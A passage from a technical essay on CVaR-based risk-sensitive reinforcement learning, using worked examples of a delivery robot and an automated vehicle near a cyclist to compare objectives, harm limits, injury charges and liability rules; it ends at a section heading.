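The protection does not cover events to which the model gives zero probability, such as tipping over on a kind of kerb that nobody knew was dangerous, because twenty times zero is still zero. It also does not cover H. In the worst case above, the adversary cuts the probability of every on-time delivery to zero, including the 1% of runs in which the robot knocks a pedestrian down, because those runs still earn 10 euros. The robot therefore prepares for far more wrecks and no injured pedestrians. If injuries are really ten times as common as the model assumes, and on-time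 deliveries without injury correspondingly rarer, the guarantee for the owner's return is unaffected.

### Carrying the reward so far

An ordinary decision process can be solved one step at a time, because the best action depends only on the current state. With CVaR it also depends on what the agent has already earned, since that determines whether the run is likely to end in the tail. Bäuerle and Ott found a way round this in 2011. *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes with Long-Run CVaR Criterion* (2022) describes their method as an outer search over the threshold with an ordinary decision process inside it. In terms of returns, it works as follows:

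1. Guess a value for c.
2. Add to the state the discounted reward k collected so far.
3. Give the agent nothing during the run and −max(c − k, 0) at the end. For a fixed c, maximising this reward is the same as minimising the expected shortfall.
4. Find the best policy by working backwards. For each state and each value of k at the last step, choose the action with the smallest expected shortfall, then use those results to choose the action one step earlier, and so on to the start.
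5. Compute c minus the expected shortfall divided by α, try another c, and keep the best result.

Many versions store what is left of c instead of k. *Provably Efficient CVaR RL in Low-rank MDPs* (2023) calls this number a budget, and it serves the same purpose as the harm budget in Lu and Yi's certificates. Unlike a CMDP, the inner problem never needs a randomised policy. As *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) explains, the expected shortfall is linear in the action probabilities, so a mixture of actions cannot do better than the best single action.

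Repeatedly finding the best policy for the current c and then moving c to that policy's VaR can get stuck on a suboptimal policy. Suppose the agent can stay at home for a guaranteed return of 0, or take a job that returns 100 with probability 96% and −1 with probability 4%. At c = 0, staying at home has no shortfall and the job has an expected shortfall of 0.04, so the agent stays at home. The VaR of staying at home is 0, so c doesn't change. But the job has a higher CVaR, 19.2 at the 5% level, and the algorithm would have found it by starting at c = 100.

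*Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) avoids this trap by computing the best policy for every starting budget on a fine grid and then searching the grid for the best c. It also changes when the agent receives feedback. In the 2011 method, the agent learns nothing about its success until the end of the run. In the 2026 method, the agent earns a reward at each step equal to the amount by which that step reduces the remaining shortfall. The total reward leads to the same best policy.

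The resulting policies stop being cautious when a run has gone so badly that the agent will end below c whatever it does. The shortfall is then c − G, so minimising its average means maximising the average return. If the run has gone so well that the agent cannot fall below c, every action is equally good by this measure, including wasteful ones. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) addresses the waste by choosing, among the policies with the best CVaR, the one with the best average return. This improved the average in every test domain without lowering the CVaR.

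Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) proposed a different algorithm based on the dual form. It keeps the current tail level in the state instead of the reward, and updates that level at each step according to how the adversary uses its budget. Tail levels lie between 0 and 1, so they are easier to put on a grid than rewards, and many later papers built on the idea. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, showed that the algorithm can return a suboptimal policy, despite published proofs to the contrary. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* traces the failure to inconsistent assignments of the tail level along different runs. The computed value can then be higher than the policy's true CVaR, which understates the risk.

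### Learning from the worst runs

When the designer has no model, the agent has to estimate the lower tail of its return distribution from experience. The standard method runs the current policy many times, keeps only the worst fraction α of the runs, and adjusts the policy to improve them. With α = 5%, it keeps 50 runs from a batch of 1,000. An average over 50 runs has about 4.5 times the statistical error of an average over 1,000 with the same spread, so the method needs a batch of 20,000 to reach the smaller error. With α = 1%, it keeps only 10 runs in 1,000.

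Discarding the good runs also loses information about what made them good. If the robot tries a better route in a few runs, those runs will probably fall outside the worst 5%, and the update ignores them. *Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) discusses this "blindness to success", a term from earlier work. In the worst case, learning stops altogether. Early in training, a robot may time out on nearly every run with the same poor return, so comparing the worst runs doesn't show how to improve.

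Mead and colleagues keep every run but cap its return at a level C, so the agent maximises E[min(G, C)]. Since min(G, C) equals C minus the shortfall below C, this is equivalent to the inner problem of Bäuerle and Ott's method. If C is the VaR of the best policy, the capped problem has the same solution as the original problem. That VaR is unknown at the start, so the algorithm estimates it from recent runs and keeps the cap at or above a chosen minimum.

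One test of Return Capping was a maze in which the short path to the goal crosses a guarded zone. A guard is present in 20% of episodes and imposes a random penalty that averages 32, twice the reward for reaching the goal. The best policy for CVaR at 5% takes a longer path around the zone. Return Capping learned this policy in all six training runs. A stronger version of the standard method, built on the PPO algorithm, learned it in two runs, took the short path in one and never reached the goal in three. The unmodified standard method never reached the goal. In a simpler maze, the PPO version learned the detour reliably, but Return Capping needed only about half as many steps to learn it.

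Luo and Delage instead add a VaR-based update to the standard one, since CVaR is an average of VaRs and some methods for learning VaR use every run. They tested this in a similar maze with α = 10% and 20 runs per update, so the standard method learned from only two of them. Their method settled quickly on the detour, while Return Capping failed to in some of the ten trainings. The choice of cap may explain part of the difference. Luo and Delage's version of Return Capping used the VaR of the best policy as the cap, which is correct in theory, but Mead and colleagues had found that in mazes this cap lets the agent settle on the short path before it discovers the detour, and that a lower cap works better. Luo and Delage leave open whether their VaR update converges from any starting point.

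### Six axioms for a robot's risk measure

Majumdar and Pavone make the main theoretical case for CVaR in robotics. They imagine a certifying agency that demands a deposit ρ(Z) against a robot's random costs Z, and they propose six conditions for this deposit.

| Axiom | Condition | Meaning for the deposit |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If Z ≤ Z′ in every outcome, ρ(Z) ≤ ρ(Z′) | A robot that never costs more needs no larger deposit |
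| Translation invariance | ρ(Z + a) = ρ(Z) + a | A fixed fee raises the deposit by exactly that fee |
| Positive homogeneity | ρ(bZ) = bρ(Z) for b ≥ 0 | Doubling every cost doubles the deposit |
| Subadditivity | ρ(Z + Z′) ≤ ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′) | Two robots together need no more than their separate deposits |
| Comonotone additivity | ρ(Z + Z′) = ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′) if Z and Z′ rise and fall together | Robots that always fail together get no discount |
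| Law invariance | Equal distributions have equal ρ | Only the size and probability of the costs matter |

CVaR meets all six axioms. VaR, which gave the absurd choice between controllers A and B, meets all of them except subadditivity. For example, if two robots each have an independent 4% chance of a failure that costs 100 euros, the VaR of each at the 5% level is zero. The chance that at least one fails is 7.84%, so the VaR of the pair is 100 euros, and an owner could avoid the deposit by registering the robots separately. The CVaR is 80 euros for each robot and about 103 euros for the pair.

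Adding the variance to the mean is another popular way to measure risk, but it violates monotonicity. Majumdar and Pavone compare a controller whose cost is 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability to one whose cost is 2, 2, 3 or 4 in the same four situations. The second costs more in the first situation and the same in the others, but its mean plus variance is lower (3.44 against 3.75) because its costs are less spread out. A robot that minimises this sum would therefore choose the second controller.

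CVaR, the plain average and the worst case all meet the six axioms. Any measure that meets them is a weighted average of CVaRs at different tail levels, so a designer who accepts the axioms only has to choose the weights. Subadditivity is the axiom most open to doubt. It rewards diversification, and Majumdar and Pavone concede that diversification has no clear meaning for, say, a humanoid robot that must keep its torso upright and its gaze on a target, because it cannot do the two separately. None of the axioms requires Z to include injuries to strangers.

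### Judging a plan at the start and along the way

CVaR of the total return can give conflicting assessments of the same plan at different times. Majumdar and Pavone show this with a two-stage tree of possible events, setting α = 2/3 and calling a plan acceptable if the CVaR of its final cost is at most zero, where a negative cost is a gain. The tree below uses invented costs and produces the same kind of conflict.

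| State after the first step | Probability | Final costs, equally likely | CVaR of the cost in that state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 10, −10, −10 | 0 |
| B | 50% | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

In state A, the worst two-thirds of the costs are 10 and one of the −10s, which average zero. In state B, every cost is zero. The plan is acceptable in both states, and the agent is certain to reach one of them. At the start, however, the worst two-thirds are the four highest of the six costs, which are 10, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 2.5, so the plan is unacceptable.

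The conflict arises because the tail calculated at the start includes only one-third of the outcomes in A but all of those in B. To stick to its original objective, an agent must use a tail level of 1/3 in A and 1 in B. If it recalculates in each state with α = 2/3, it may abandon its original plan. Majumdar and Pavone warn that such inconsistency can lead an agent to seek losses deliberately. The lottery winner in the previous section has a similar problem with an averaged limit.

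The usual remedy is to nest the risk measure. The agent applies CVaR to the last step, adds the result to the cost of the step before, applies CVaR again, and continues back to the start:

ρ = Z₀ + CVaR(Z₁ + CVaR(Z₂ + … + CVaR(Z_N))).

Each CVaR here is computed from what the agent will know at that point. In the tree, both states have a risk of zero, so the risk at the start is also zero and the conflict disappears. The agent also doesn't need to remember its earlier rewards. Majumdar and Pavone recommend this form for tasks with many decisions, but admit that the result is hard to interpret because it is no longer the average of the worst 5%, or any other fixed fraction, of runs.

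The nested measure can also be extremely pessimistic. Suppose a robot takes ten steps and has an independent 5% chance of losing one euro at each. The average total loss in the worst 5% of runs is about 2.25 euros. The nested measure at 5% gives 10 euros, which is the loss if every step goes wrong, an outcome with a probability of about one in ten trillion. Lee and colleagues use a third option, applying CVaR to the rewards of individual steps, pooled over the whole run. For a fixed threshold, this is ordinary reinforcement learning with a modified reward, but it measures how bad the worst steps are rather than the worst runs. The CVaR of the whole return is by far the easiest of the three to explain to an owner or regulator who has to choose α, and most recent algorithms optimise it.

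### Detours, familiar routes and refusals

Agents that maximise the CVaR of their own return accept a lower average return in exchange for more certainty. In Muni and colleagues' tests, a robot crossed a grid with craters and received a penalty of 1 for each step and 10 for each crater it entered. When α fell below about 0.5 to 0.6, the robot switched from a direct corridor to a longer route with less risk of entering a crater.

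Mead and colleagues' simulated car shows the price of certainty more exactly. It chooses between types of road with random travel costs:

| Road | Cost (40%, 30% and 30% probability) | Average | Average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane | 7, 7, 8 | 7.3 | 8 |
| Street | 4, 5, 11 | 6.4 | 11 |
| Main road | 2, 4, 13 | 5.9 | 13 |
| Highway | 1, 2, 18 | 6.4 | 18 |

For a single stretch, an agent that minimises average cost takes the main road. An agent that uses CVaR at 5% takes the lane, accepting an average cost 1.4 higher to avoid a possible cost of 13. Over many independent stretches, good and bad luck partly cancel, so on trips of about 40 stretches or more, the main road also has the better CVaR.

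An agent may also prefer familiar options because, when it has tried an option only a few times, it is unsure of the tail and may overestimate the danger. The CVaR formula itself does not penalise novelty. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in a maze with a short risky path and a long safe one. The agent limited the CVaR of a separate cost, not of its own return, but the difficulty is the same. It explored so little that it never learned the long path was safe, and it took neither path. Using optimistic estimates of reward and cost during exploration led the agent to the safe path.

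An agent that maximises the CVaR of its own return may also decline the task. If it can stay in the depot for a guaranteed return of zero, it will do so whenever the average of the worst outcomes from leaving is negative. The delivery robot earns 7.7 euros per run on average, but its CVaR is negative at any tail level below 23%, so at those levels the policy that maximises CVaR is never to leave the depot.

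An agent can also refuse to act because training failed to find a better policy. Mead and colleagues tested a betting game in which the agent starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets, each with an 80% chance of winning. Staking everything each time maximises the average return but leaves the agent with nothing in about 74% of games. An agent trained with the standard CVaR method learned to bet nothing, which gave a CVaR of about zero. Return Capping, another training method, found a way of betting with a clearly better CVaR at the same 20% tail level.

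## One vehicle and four manoeuvres under each objective

Detours, small bets and undelivered parcels affect only the agent and its owner. This invented example adds somebody else who can get hurt. An automated vehicle is driving next to a lorry that has started shedding its load, and a cyclist is riding on the vehicle's other side. The designer has scored the outcomes in points. A quick trip earns the most, a delay loses points, and a crash loses 200. Injuring the cyclist deducts no points, so the return does not include that harm.

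| Manoeuvre | Return | Expected return | CVaR at 5% | Chance of injuring the cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: keep speed | +100 (94%) or −100 (6%) | 88 | −100 | 0.2% |
| B: move into the cycle lane | +90 | 90 | 90 | 2% |
| C: brake in lane | +95 (98%) or −105 (2%) | 91 | 15 | 0.05% |
| D: stop and wait | +50 | 50 | 50 | 0.01% |

B and D always earn the same amount, so their CVaR equals their return. A crashes in 6% of runs, which means that its worst 5% are all crashes. The expected return of C is 93.1 − 2.1 = 91. Its worst 5% consist of the 2% of runs that end in a crash and another 3% that go well:

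CVaR = (2% × −105 + 3% × 95) / 5% = (−2.10 + 2.85) / 0.05 = 15.

Sarykalin and colleagues warn against reading CVaR as the average of all outcomes at or below the VaR. Here, with a VaR of 95, that misreading would give 91 and change the decision, because the agent would prefer C to B.

### Expected return and own-return CVaR

An agent that maximises expected return brakes in its lane, because that manoeuvre has the highest average return, 91 points. This happens to be fairly safe for the cyclist, but if B earned 92 points instead of 90, the same agent would drive into the cycle lane.

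An agent that maximises the CVaR of its own return chooses B, which would injure about 200 cyclists in 10,000 such encounters, compared with about five for C. To avoid a 2% chance of crashing, the agent accepts a 2% chance of injuring somebody else. This result depends little on the tail level. For α of 2% or more, the CVaR of C is 95 − 4/α, which stays below 90 until α reaches 80%. Even an agent that averaged over the worst three-quarters of its runs would therefore choose B.

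*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder version of this conflict in 683 simulated traffic scenarios. The simulated vehicle balances travel efficiency against risk, defined as the expected severity of a collision rather than as a CVaR. The "egoistic" version counts only the risk to itself, while the "collective" version averages that risk with the risk to other road users. At one T-junction, the egoistic vehicle turned left ahead of the approaching traffic, while the collective one stopped to let a car pass. Overall, the collective vehicle's own risk was 7.5% to 8.7% higher than the egoistic vehicle's, and the risk to each of the other road users was 8.4% to 22.3% lower.

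These differences are far smaller than the factor of 40 between B and C. One likely reason is that a collision often damages both sides, so a vehicle that avoids collisions for its own sake also protects others, whereas B is defined to be harmless to the vehicle. The exact percentages depend on the simulation, in which Tolksdorf and colleagues set by hand how uncertain other road users were about the vehicle's movements, and traffic did not react to the vehicle.

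### The same objectives under a harm limit

A harm limit of 0.1% rules out A and B. The agent that maximises expected return still chooses C, so the limit doesn't lower its return and the implied penalty on harm is zero. The limit is still useful because it could change the agent's choice if the returns were slightly different. If B earned 92, for example, the limit would keep the agent out of the cycle lane in at least 97% of runs.

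The combined rule maximises CVaR(G, 5%) subject to the same 0.1% limit. It chooses D, whose CVaR is 50, against 15 for C. The limit protects the cyclist, while maximising CVaR protects the owner from C's 2% chance of losing 105 points. The owner's average return is 41 points lower than under C, although C's crashes reduce the average by only 4 points (2% of 200). Keeping out of the cycle lane lowers the CVaR by 40 points compared with B.

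D is also the safest manoeuvre for the cyclist, but the combined rule does not distinguish between levels of harm within the limit. Suppose the vehicle randomly takes B in 4.5% of runs and D in the rest. The worst 5% of runs still all earn 50, so the CVaR is unchanged and the mixture ties with D alone, although the chance of injury rises tenfold to about 0.1%. In *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs*, Rigter, Duckworth and colleagues (2021) recommend breaking such ties by expected return. This would select the mixture, which averages 51.8 points, and use the whole harm allowance to gain 1.8 points. Breaking the tie in favour of the lower chance of injury would select D alone.

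Researchers have studied similar combinations, mostly with other constraints. Ahmadi, Rosolia and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes*, plan routes for a Mars rover with a risk-averse objective and separate limits on quantities such as fuel or communication. Both the objective and the limits use nested risk measures. The problem is generally not convex, so their method computes a lower bound on the optimal objective value and a policy that may be suboptimal. A designer could limit harm to bystanders instead of fuel use, but the problem would still be hard to solve.

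The framework of Lee and colleagues also allows a CVaR objective with constraints. It applies CVaR to single-step rewards, which here equal the whole return because the vehicle makes only one decision. Their experiments instead maximise average reward under a CVaR limit, and they show how much a strict limit can reduce reward. On four simulated navigation tasks, an unconstrained agent accumulated between 38 and 207 units of cost per episode, while the constrained agent averaged zero over its last ten episodes. With the constraint, reward fell from 24.3 to 2.6 on one task, from 60.2 to 39.2 on another and from 21.9 to 13.6 on a third, but rose from 0.9 to 2.4 on the fourth. Ten episodes without cost are weak evidence of safety, because at 95% confidence they rule out only violation rates above about 26% per episode.

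### Tightening and loosening the limit

At a harm limit of 0.03%, D is the only single manoeuvre the vehicle may use, and it earns 50. A vehicle that can randomise does better by taking C in a share q of runs and D in the others. The limit requires

0.05% × q + 0.01% × (1 − q) ≤ 0.03%,

so q can be as high as one-half, and the expected return is (91 + 50)/2 = 70.5. The implied price of harm is the slope between the two manoeuvres:

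(91 − 50) / (0.0005 − 0.0001) = 102,500 points per injured cyclist.

Loosening the limit from 0.03% to 0.031% would therefore earn the owner about one extra point per run.

Ono, El Chamie and colleagues (2016) prove in *Mixed Strategy for Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* that, with K constraints on expected values, an optimal policy needs to mix at most K + 1 plans, even when states and actions are continuous. With a single harm limit, the vehicle therefore needs to mix at most two manoeuvres, however many are available.

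The multiplier can also be calculated for a longer decision process. In an example from *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), an owner decides when to replace a worn engine, subject to a budget of 0.2 on the discounted frequency of replacement. The best deterministic policy within the budget never replaces the engine and returns 3.45. Replacing a high-mileage engine with probability 41% uses the whole budget and returns 4.67. Dividing the gain of 1.22 by the budget of 0.2 gives the multiplier, about 6.09.

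The next table varies the vehicle's limit and allows randomisation throughout.

| Harm limit | Highest expected return | Value | Implied price of harm | Highest CVaR at 5% | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 25% C, 75% D | 60.25 | 102,500 | D | 50 |
| 0.03% | 50% C, 50% D | 70.5 | 102,500 | D | 50 |
| 0.1% | C | 91 | 0 | D | 50 |
| 1.5% | C | 91 | 0 | 74% B, 26% C | 70 |
| 2% | C | 91 | 0 | B | 90 |

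For expected return, the penalty for an injury is 102,500 at any limit between 0.01% and 0.05%, and zero above that. A designer who raised the limit from 0.04% to 0.06% would reduce this penalty to zero, although nothing about injuries had changed.

The combined rule, by contrast, stays with D at every limit from 0.01% up to 1%, because mixing in C lowers the CVaR. An equal mixture of C and D has a CVaR of (1% × −105 + 4% × 50)/5% = 19, compared with 50 for D alone and 32.5 for the average of the two manoeuvres' CVaRs. In general, the CVaR of a mixture is never higher than the corresponding average of the CVaRs, because the bad runs of the riskier manoeuvre take up a disproportionate part of the tail. Above 1%, a mixture of B and C has a higher CVaR than D, and at 2% the vehicle uses B all the time.

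With the limit at 0.1%, the combined rule's multiplier is zero, because loosening the limit slightly would not raise the CVaR. The multiplier, which *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) calls a shadow price, measures only the effect of small changes. Removing the limit would raise the CVaR from 50 to 90, so a multiplier of zero does not mean that the limit has no effect on the CVaR.

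This also causes trouble for algorithms that search for the best policy by adjusting a penalty on harm. If the agent maximises its CVaR minus a penalty for each expected injury, it prefers B when the penalty is below about 2,010 and D when it is above. Under a 0.1% limit, the learner would therefore swing between D, with harm below the limit, and B, with harm far above it. If training stopped while the learner was on B, the finished vehicle would drive into the cycle lane.

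Randomising solves this problem when the objective is expected return, because the mixture achieves the value that the pricing method predicts. It does not solve it when the objective is CVaR, since the lowest penalised value at any price is 51.8 and no permitted policy has a CVaR above 50. Lee and colleagues prove that prices recover the right answer when the CVaR threshold is fixed and some policy stays strictly within the limits. They leave open whether this result extends to the full problem without further conditions. It does not hold for the vehicle, because the best threshold is 90 for B and 50 for D.

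### A route that endangers ten people

A fifth option, Route E, takes the vehicle past a crowded bus stop. It earns 92 points for certain and has a 0.09% chance of injuring ten people, so its expected number of injuries is 0.009. In the table, the vehicle must choose a single manoeuvre.

| Rule | Choice without E | Choice with E | Expected injuries without E | Expected injuries with E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
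| Expected return | C | E | 0.0005 | 0.009 |
| Own-return CVaR | B | E | 0.02 | 0.009 |
| Expected return, chance of harm at most 0.1% | C | E | 0.0005 | 0.009 |
| CVaR, chance of harm at most 0.1% | D | E | 0.0001 | 0.009 |
| Expected return, at most 0.001 expected injuries | C | C | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| CVaR, at most 0.001 expected injuries | D | D | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The chance-constrained controller takes E because E's 0.09% risk is within the limit, and the constraint does not depend on how many people the vehicle might injure. Tangri and Calliess note that a chance constraint is equivalent to a limit on the VaR of the cost, and for E the VaR of the number of injuries at the 0.1% level is zero. The combined rule does worst because its expected injuries rise by a factor of 90. The own-return CVaR controller also switches to E and happens to do less harm than before, but it would have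 switched even if E endangered a hundred people.

A limit of 0.001 expected injuries rules out always using E, which causes nine times that many. But if the vehicle may randomise, the controller that maximises expected return will use E in one run out of 17 and C in the others. This brings expected injuries to exactly 0.001 and raises the return from 91 to 91.06. Relaxing the limit now raises the return by about 118 points per additional expected injury, compared with 102,500 at the tighter limit.

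Route E would break the limit on expected injuries even if it endangered only two people, so the designer does not need an accurate estimate of the number at the bus stop. VaR therefore gains little here from its insensitivity to the largest losses. According to Sarykalin and colleagues, that insensitivity can be an advantage when the model of the extreme tail is poor, because bad estimates of those losses do not affect VaR.

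The designer could instead limit the CVaR of injuries, the kind of safety measure that *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) recommends, by requiring that the worst 0.1% of runs injure at most one person each on average. E averages nine injuries in those runs, so the vehicle may not use it. C passes with an average of one-half, and B passes with exactly one, because it injures a single cyclist in each of those runs. B also injures cyclists in another 1.9% of runs, but these don't affect the average. A designer who wanted to exclude both B and E would need a limit on frequency as well, or a limit on the expected number of injuries.

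Some planners combine several criteria. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) sets a maximum acceptable risk but also minimises overall risk, gives priority to the worst-off, treats people equally and considers responsibility. Minimising overall risk would count against E even when E's chance of harm is acceptable.

### What depends on the numbers

Suppose that a high kerb separates the cycle lane from the road and would certainly damage a wheel, so that B earns 40 points instead of 90. The CVaRs of the original four manoeuvres are then −100, 40, 15 and 50, and the agent that maximises its own CVaR chooses D, the least harmful of the four, even without a harm limit. The agent that maximises expected return still chooses C, with or without the 0.1% limit, and C is five times as likely as D to injure the cyclist. The kerb therefore reverses which objective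 is safer for the cyclist, although it doesn't change the danger to the cyclist in any of the manoeuvres.

The combined rule's choice depends on the tail level. At α = 10%, the CVaR of C is 95 − 40 = 55, which is higher than the 50 of D, so the vehicle brakes instead of stopping. The choice switches at α of about 8.9%, so a designer who picked 5% or 10% out of habit would also be deciding whether the vehicle gives up 41 points per run.

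The implied exchange rate between return and injuries depends on which manoeuvres are available. If braking harder always earned 85 points and had a 0.02% chance of injury, the best expected return under the 0.03% limit would rise from 70.5 to 87, and the exchange rate would fall from 102,500 to 20,000 points per injury.

Other results hold for any numbers. Tightening a limit can never raise the best achievable expected return or CVaR. If the estimated probabilities are right, any policy that satisfies the limit keeps the actual chance of harm within it, though in this example such a policy exists only if the limit is at least 0.01%. The CVaR of the agent's own return does not depend on the chance of injury unless the designer deducts points for injury. Without that deduction, an agent maximising CVaR with the original returns would still choose B if the chance of injury were 100% instead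 of 2%.

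## What changes when harm to others is priced into the return

Designers can deduct L points from the agent's return for each injury. Harm to others then becomes one of the agent's own losses, so an agent that guards against its worst runs will also guard against injuring people.

### How much a rare harm weighs

Suppose the agent earns g in runs without harm and g − L in the fraction p of runs in which it injures somebody. Sorted from worst to best, the harmful runs come first. If p is at most α, the tail contains all of them, and harmless runs make up the remaining α − p:

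CVaR = [p(g − L) + (α − p)g] / α = g − L × p/α.

If p is larger than α, every run in the tail is harmful and the CVaR is g − L. Both cases fit one formula:

fall in CVaR = L × min(p/α, 1).

A penalty of L for a harm with probability p lowers the expected return by L × p. If the harm is rarer than α, the penalty lowers the CVaR by 1/α times as much. With α = 5%, a penalty of 1,000 points for an injury that happens in 0.1% of runs lowers the mean by one point and the CVaR by 20.

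We assume that the vehicle beside the lorry never both crashes and injures the cyclist in the same run. The charge changes the four manoeuvres as follows.

| Manoeuvre | Expected return | CVaR at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| A: keep speed | 88 − 0.002L | −100 up to L = 200, then −100 − 0.04(L − 200) |
| B: move into the cycle lane | 90 − 0.02L | 90 − 0.4L |
| C: brake in lane | 91 − 0.0005L | 15 − 0.01L |
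| D: stop and wait | 50 − 0.0001L | 50 − 0.002L |

The agent that maximises CVaR switches from B to D at L ≈ 100.5, when 90 − 0.4L falls below 50 − 0.002L. That is about half of what the vehicle loses in a crash, and any serious valuation of an injury would be far higher. The agent that maximises expected return stays with C until L reaches 102,500. Between these two values, tail aversion makes the vehicle safer for the cyclist. When L is 50 points, the tail-averse agent injures 200 cyclists in 10,000 encounters and the other agent injures five. When L is 5,000 points, the tail-averse agent injures one and the other still injures five.

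The charge makes the agent avoid the cycle lane, but the agent then stops instead of braking because braking carries a 2% risk of damage to the vehicle. The designer values each injury at 5,000 points, so avoiding four injuries in 10,000 encounters is worth 2 points per run, but the agent gives up 41 points of average return to avoid them. With α = 10%, it would switch from B to C at a charge of about 179 and from C to D only at 1,250.

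A charge for each person injured also accounts for how many people are in danger, unlike the chance constraint. An accident on route E, which passes the crowded bus stop, now reduces the return by 10L. The agent that maximises expected return switches from E to C at a charge of about 118. The tail-averse agent switches from E to D only at about 236, so it is the more dangerous agent between those two charges.

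### Saturation

Once the probability of harm p exceeds α, the CVaR no longer depends on p. Suppose a delivery robot with α = 1% injures somebody in 4% of its runs, and a better sensor would halve that. Its CVaR is g − L with or without the sensor. If the sensor uses a cent of electricity per run, an agent that maximises CVaR will do without it, whereas one that maximises expected return would pay up to 0.02L. Raising the charge L doesn't help, because it lowers both CVaRs equally. The CVaR agent benefits from reducing harm only if it can get the probability below 1%.

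Because of the same flat stretch, an agent that already injures somebody in 1% of its runs could injure somebody in all of them without lowering its CVaR. A designer may choose a small α out of caution and so remove the incentive to reduce a common harm. At α = 5%, the sensor would raise the CVaR by 0.4L.

### Crowding out

A charge affects CVaR only if the harmful runs fall in the tail, and other losses may already fill it. Suppose a vehicle fault gives a return of −1,000 in 5% of runs, whatever the vehicle does. Those runs are then the worst 5%, and the CVaR is −1,000. Driving into the cycle lane injures the cyclist in another 2% of runs, each with a return of 90 − L. As long as L is below 1,090, those runs have higher returns than the faulty ones and stay out of the tail.

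All four manoeuvres then have the same CVaR at moderate charges for harm. Breaking the tie by expected return would select C, which is fairly safe. But if B reduced the loss from the fault by just one point, the agent would choose B, because CVaR counts only the faulty runs here.

Manoeuvre A shows the effect without an added fault. The vehicle crashes in 6% of runs, so a charge of up to 200 points leaves the CVaR at −100, even if the vehicle injures the cyclist in every run without a crash. The more dangerous a task is for the agent itself, the larger the charge has to be before harm to others affects the CVaR.

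Computing the CVaR first and then subtracting a charge for each expected injury, as in the previous section, avoids both problems because every reduction in harm counts in full. But the charge loses the extra weight of 1/α, which is why the vehicle left the cycle lane only when the charge reached about 2,010 points per injury, instead of 100.5.

### Liability that ends at the owner's assets

Suppose the agent's reward reflects what its owner pays, and the owner can lose at most 100 points for an injury. The CVaR of B is then 90 − 40 = 50, and that of D is 49.8, so the vehicle drives into the cycle lane whether the true damage is 1,000 points or ten million. Clipping large penalties to keep learning stable has the same effect.

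The deposit in Majumdar and Pavone's certification scheme can understate harm to others, because it counts an injury only as the amount the owner has to pay. Their examples of costs are fuel, time, crashes, wear and repairs. Even if the owner is fully liable, a deposit equal to the CVaR may not cover the damage. If an injury costs a million euros and happens in 0.1% of runs, the deposit at α = 5% is 1,000,000 × 0.1/5 = 20,000 euros, or 2% of the damage. If the law then limited the owner's liability to the deposit, the recalculated deposit would be 400 euros, and lowering the limit to match would reduce it to 8.

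Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed the underlying difficulty for people and firms. Someone with assets of $30,000 treats an accident that creates a liability of $100,000 exactly like one that creates a liability of $30,000. In Shavell's model, an injurer chooses a level of care x, an accident happens with probability p(x), and the victim loses ℓ. Efficient care minimises

x + p(x)ℓ,

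the cost of care plus the expected loss. A risk-neutral injurer with assets y < ℓ who must pay for every accident minimises x + p(x)y instead. With very low assets, injurers take no care at all, and above that level care rises with assets. Shavell adds that risk-averse injurers who can pay in full would presumably take more than efficient care, as the tail-averse vehicle does when it stops at a charge of 5,000.

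The cap therefore also affects agents that maximise expected return, not just those that use CVaR. If an injury costs 200,000 points, D is the best manoeuvre on average. An owner with assets of 50,000 who maximises expected return will still choose C, because they would switch to D only if the injury cost them at least 102,500. The tail-averse agent chooses wrongly only if the cap is below about 100.5, but its error is then much larger.

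### Insurance, deposits and standards of care

Shavell discusses compulsory liability insurance as one remedy. If insurers can observe how careful a client is and set the premium accordingly, the client takes efficient care. If they can't, a fully insured client has no reason to take care.

Insurance also changes the vehicle's behaviour. If the owner pays a fair premium of L × p that depends on the manoeuvre, the premium is the same in good runs and bad, so it lowers the CVaR by L × p rather than L × p/α. The tail-averse agent then leaves the cycle lane when the injury charge reaches 2,010 points instead of 100.5. If insurance also covered damage to the vehicle on the same terms, every manoeuvre would have a guaranteed return equal to its mean, and the agent would brake in its lane at any charge below 102,500. With a flat premium, all four CVaRs fall by the same amount, and the agent chooses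 B however large the injury charge is.

A minimum asset requirement, the legal counterpart of the deposit, ensures that owners have something to lose, but it can also exclude people who would operate responsibly. Shavell gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause losses of several million dollars but has an expected loss of about $100,000. A requirement of $2 million would keep out operators who are willing to pay the $100,000 and take reasonable care. Shavell (2005) returns to both remedies in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, with the same reservations about excluding poorer operators and about insurers who cannot observe care.

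Negligence works more like a threshold, because injurers pay only if they took less than due care. Meeting that standard removes their whole liability as well as making an accident less likely. In Shavell's model, some injurers therefore take efficient care even though they couldn't pay for the full loss. Direct safety regulation doesn't depend on the injurer's assets, provided that the regulator knows what to require. But an operator who complies pays nothing for the harm that remains, and may therefore do too much of the activity. A harm limit on each run has the same problem, since a vehicle that satisfies it can make ten times as many trips and injure ten times as many people.

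### Fixing the price or fixing the harm

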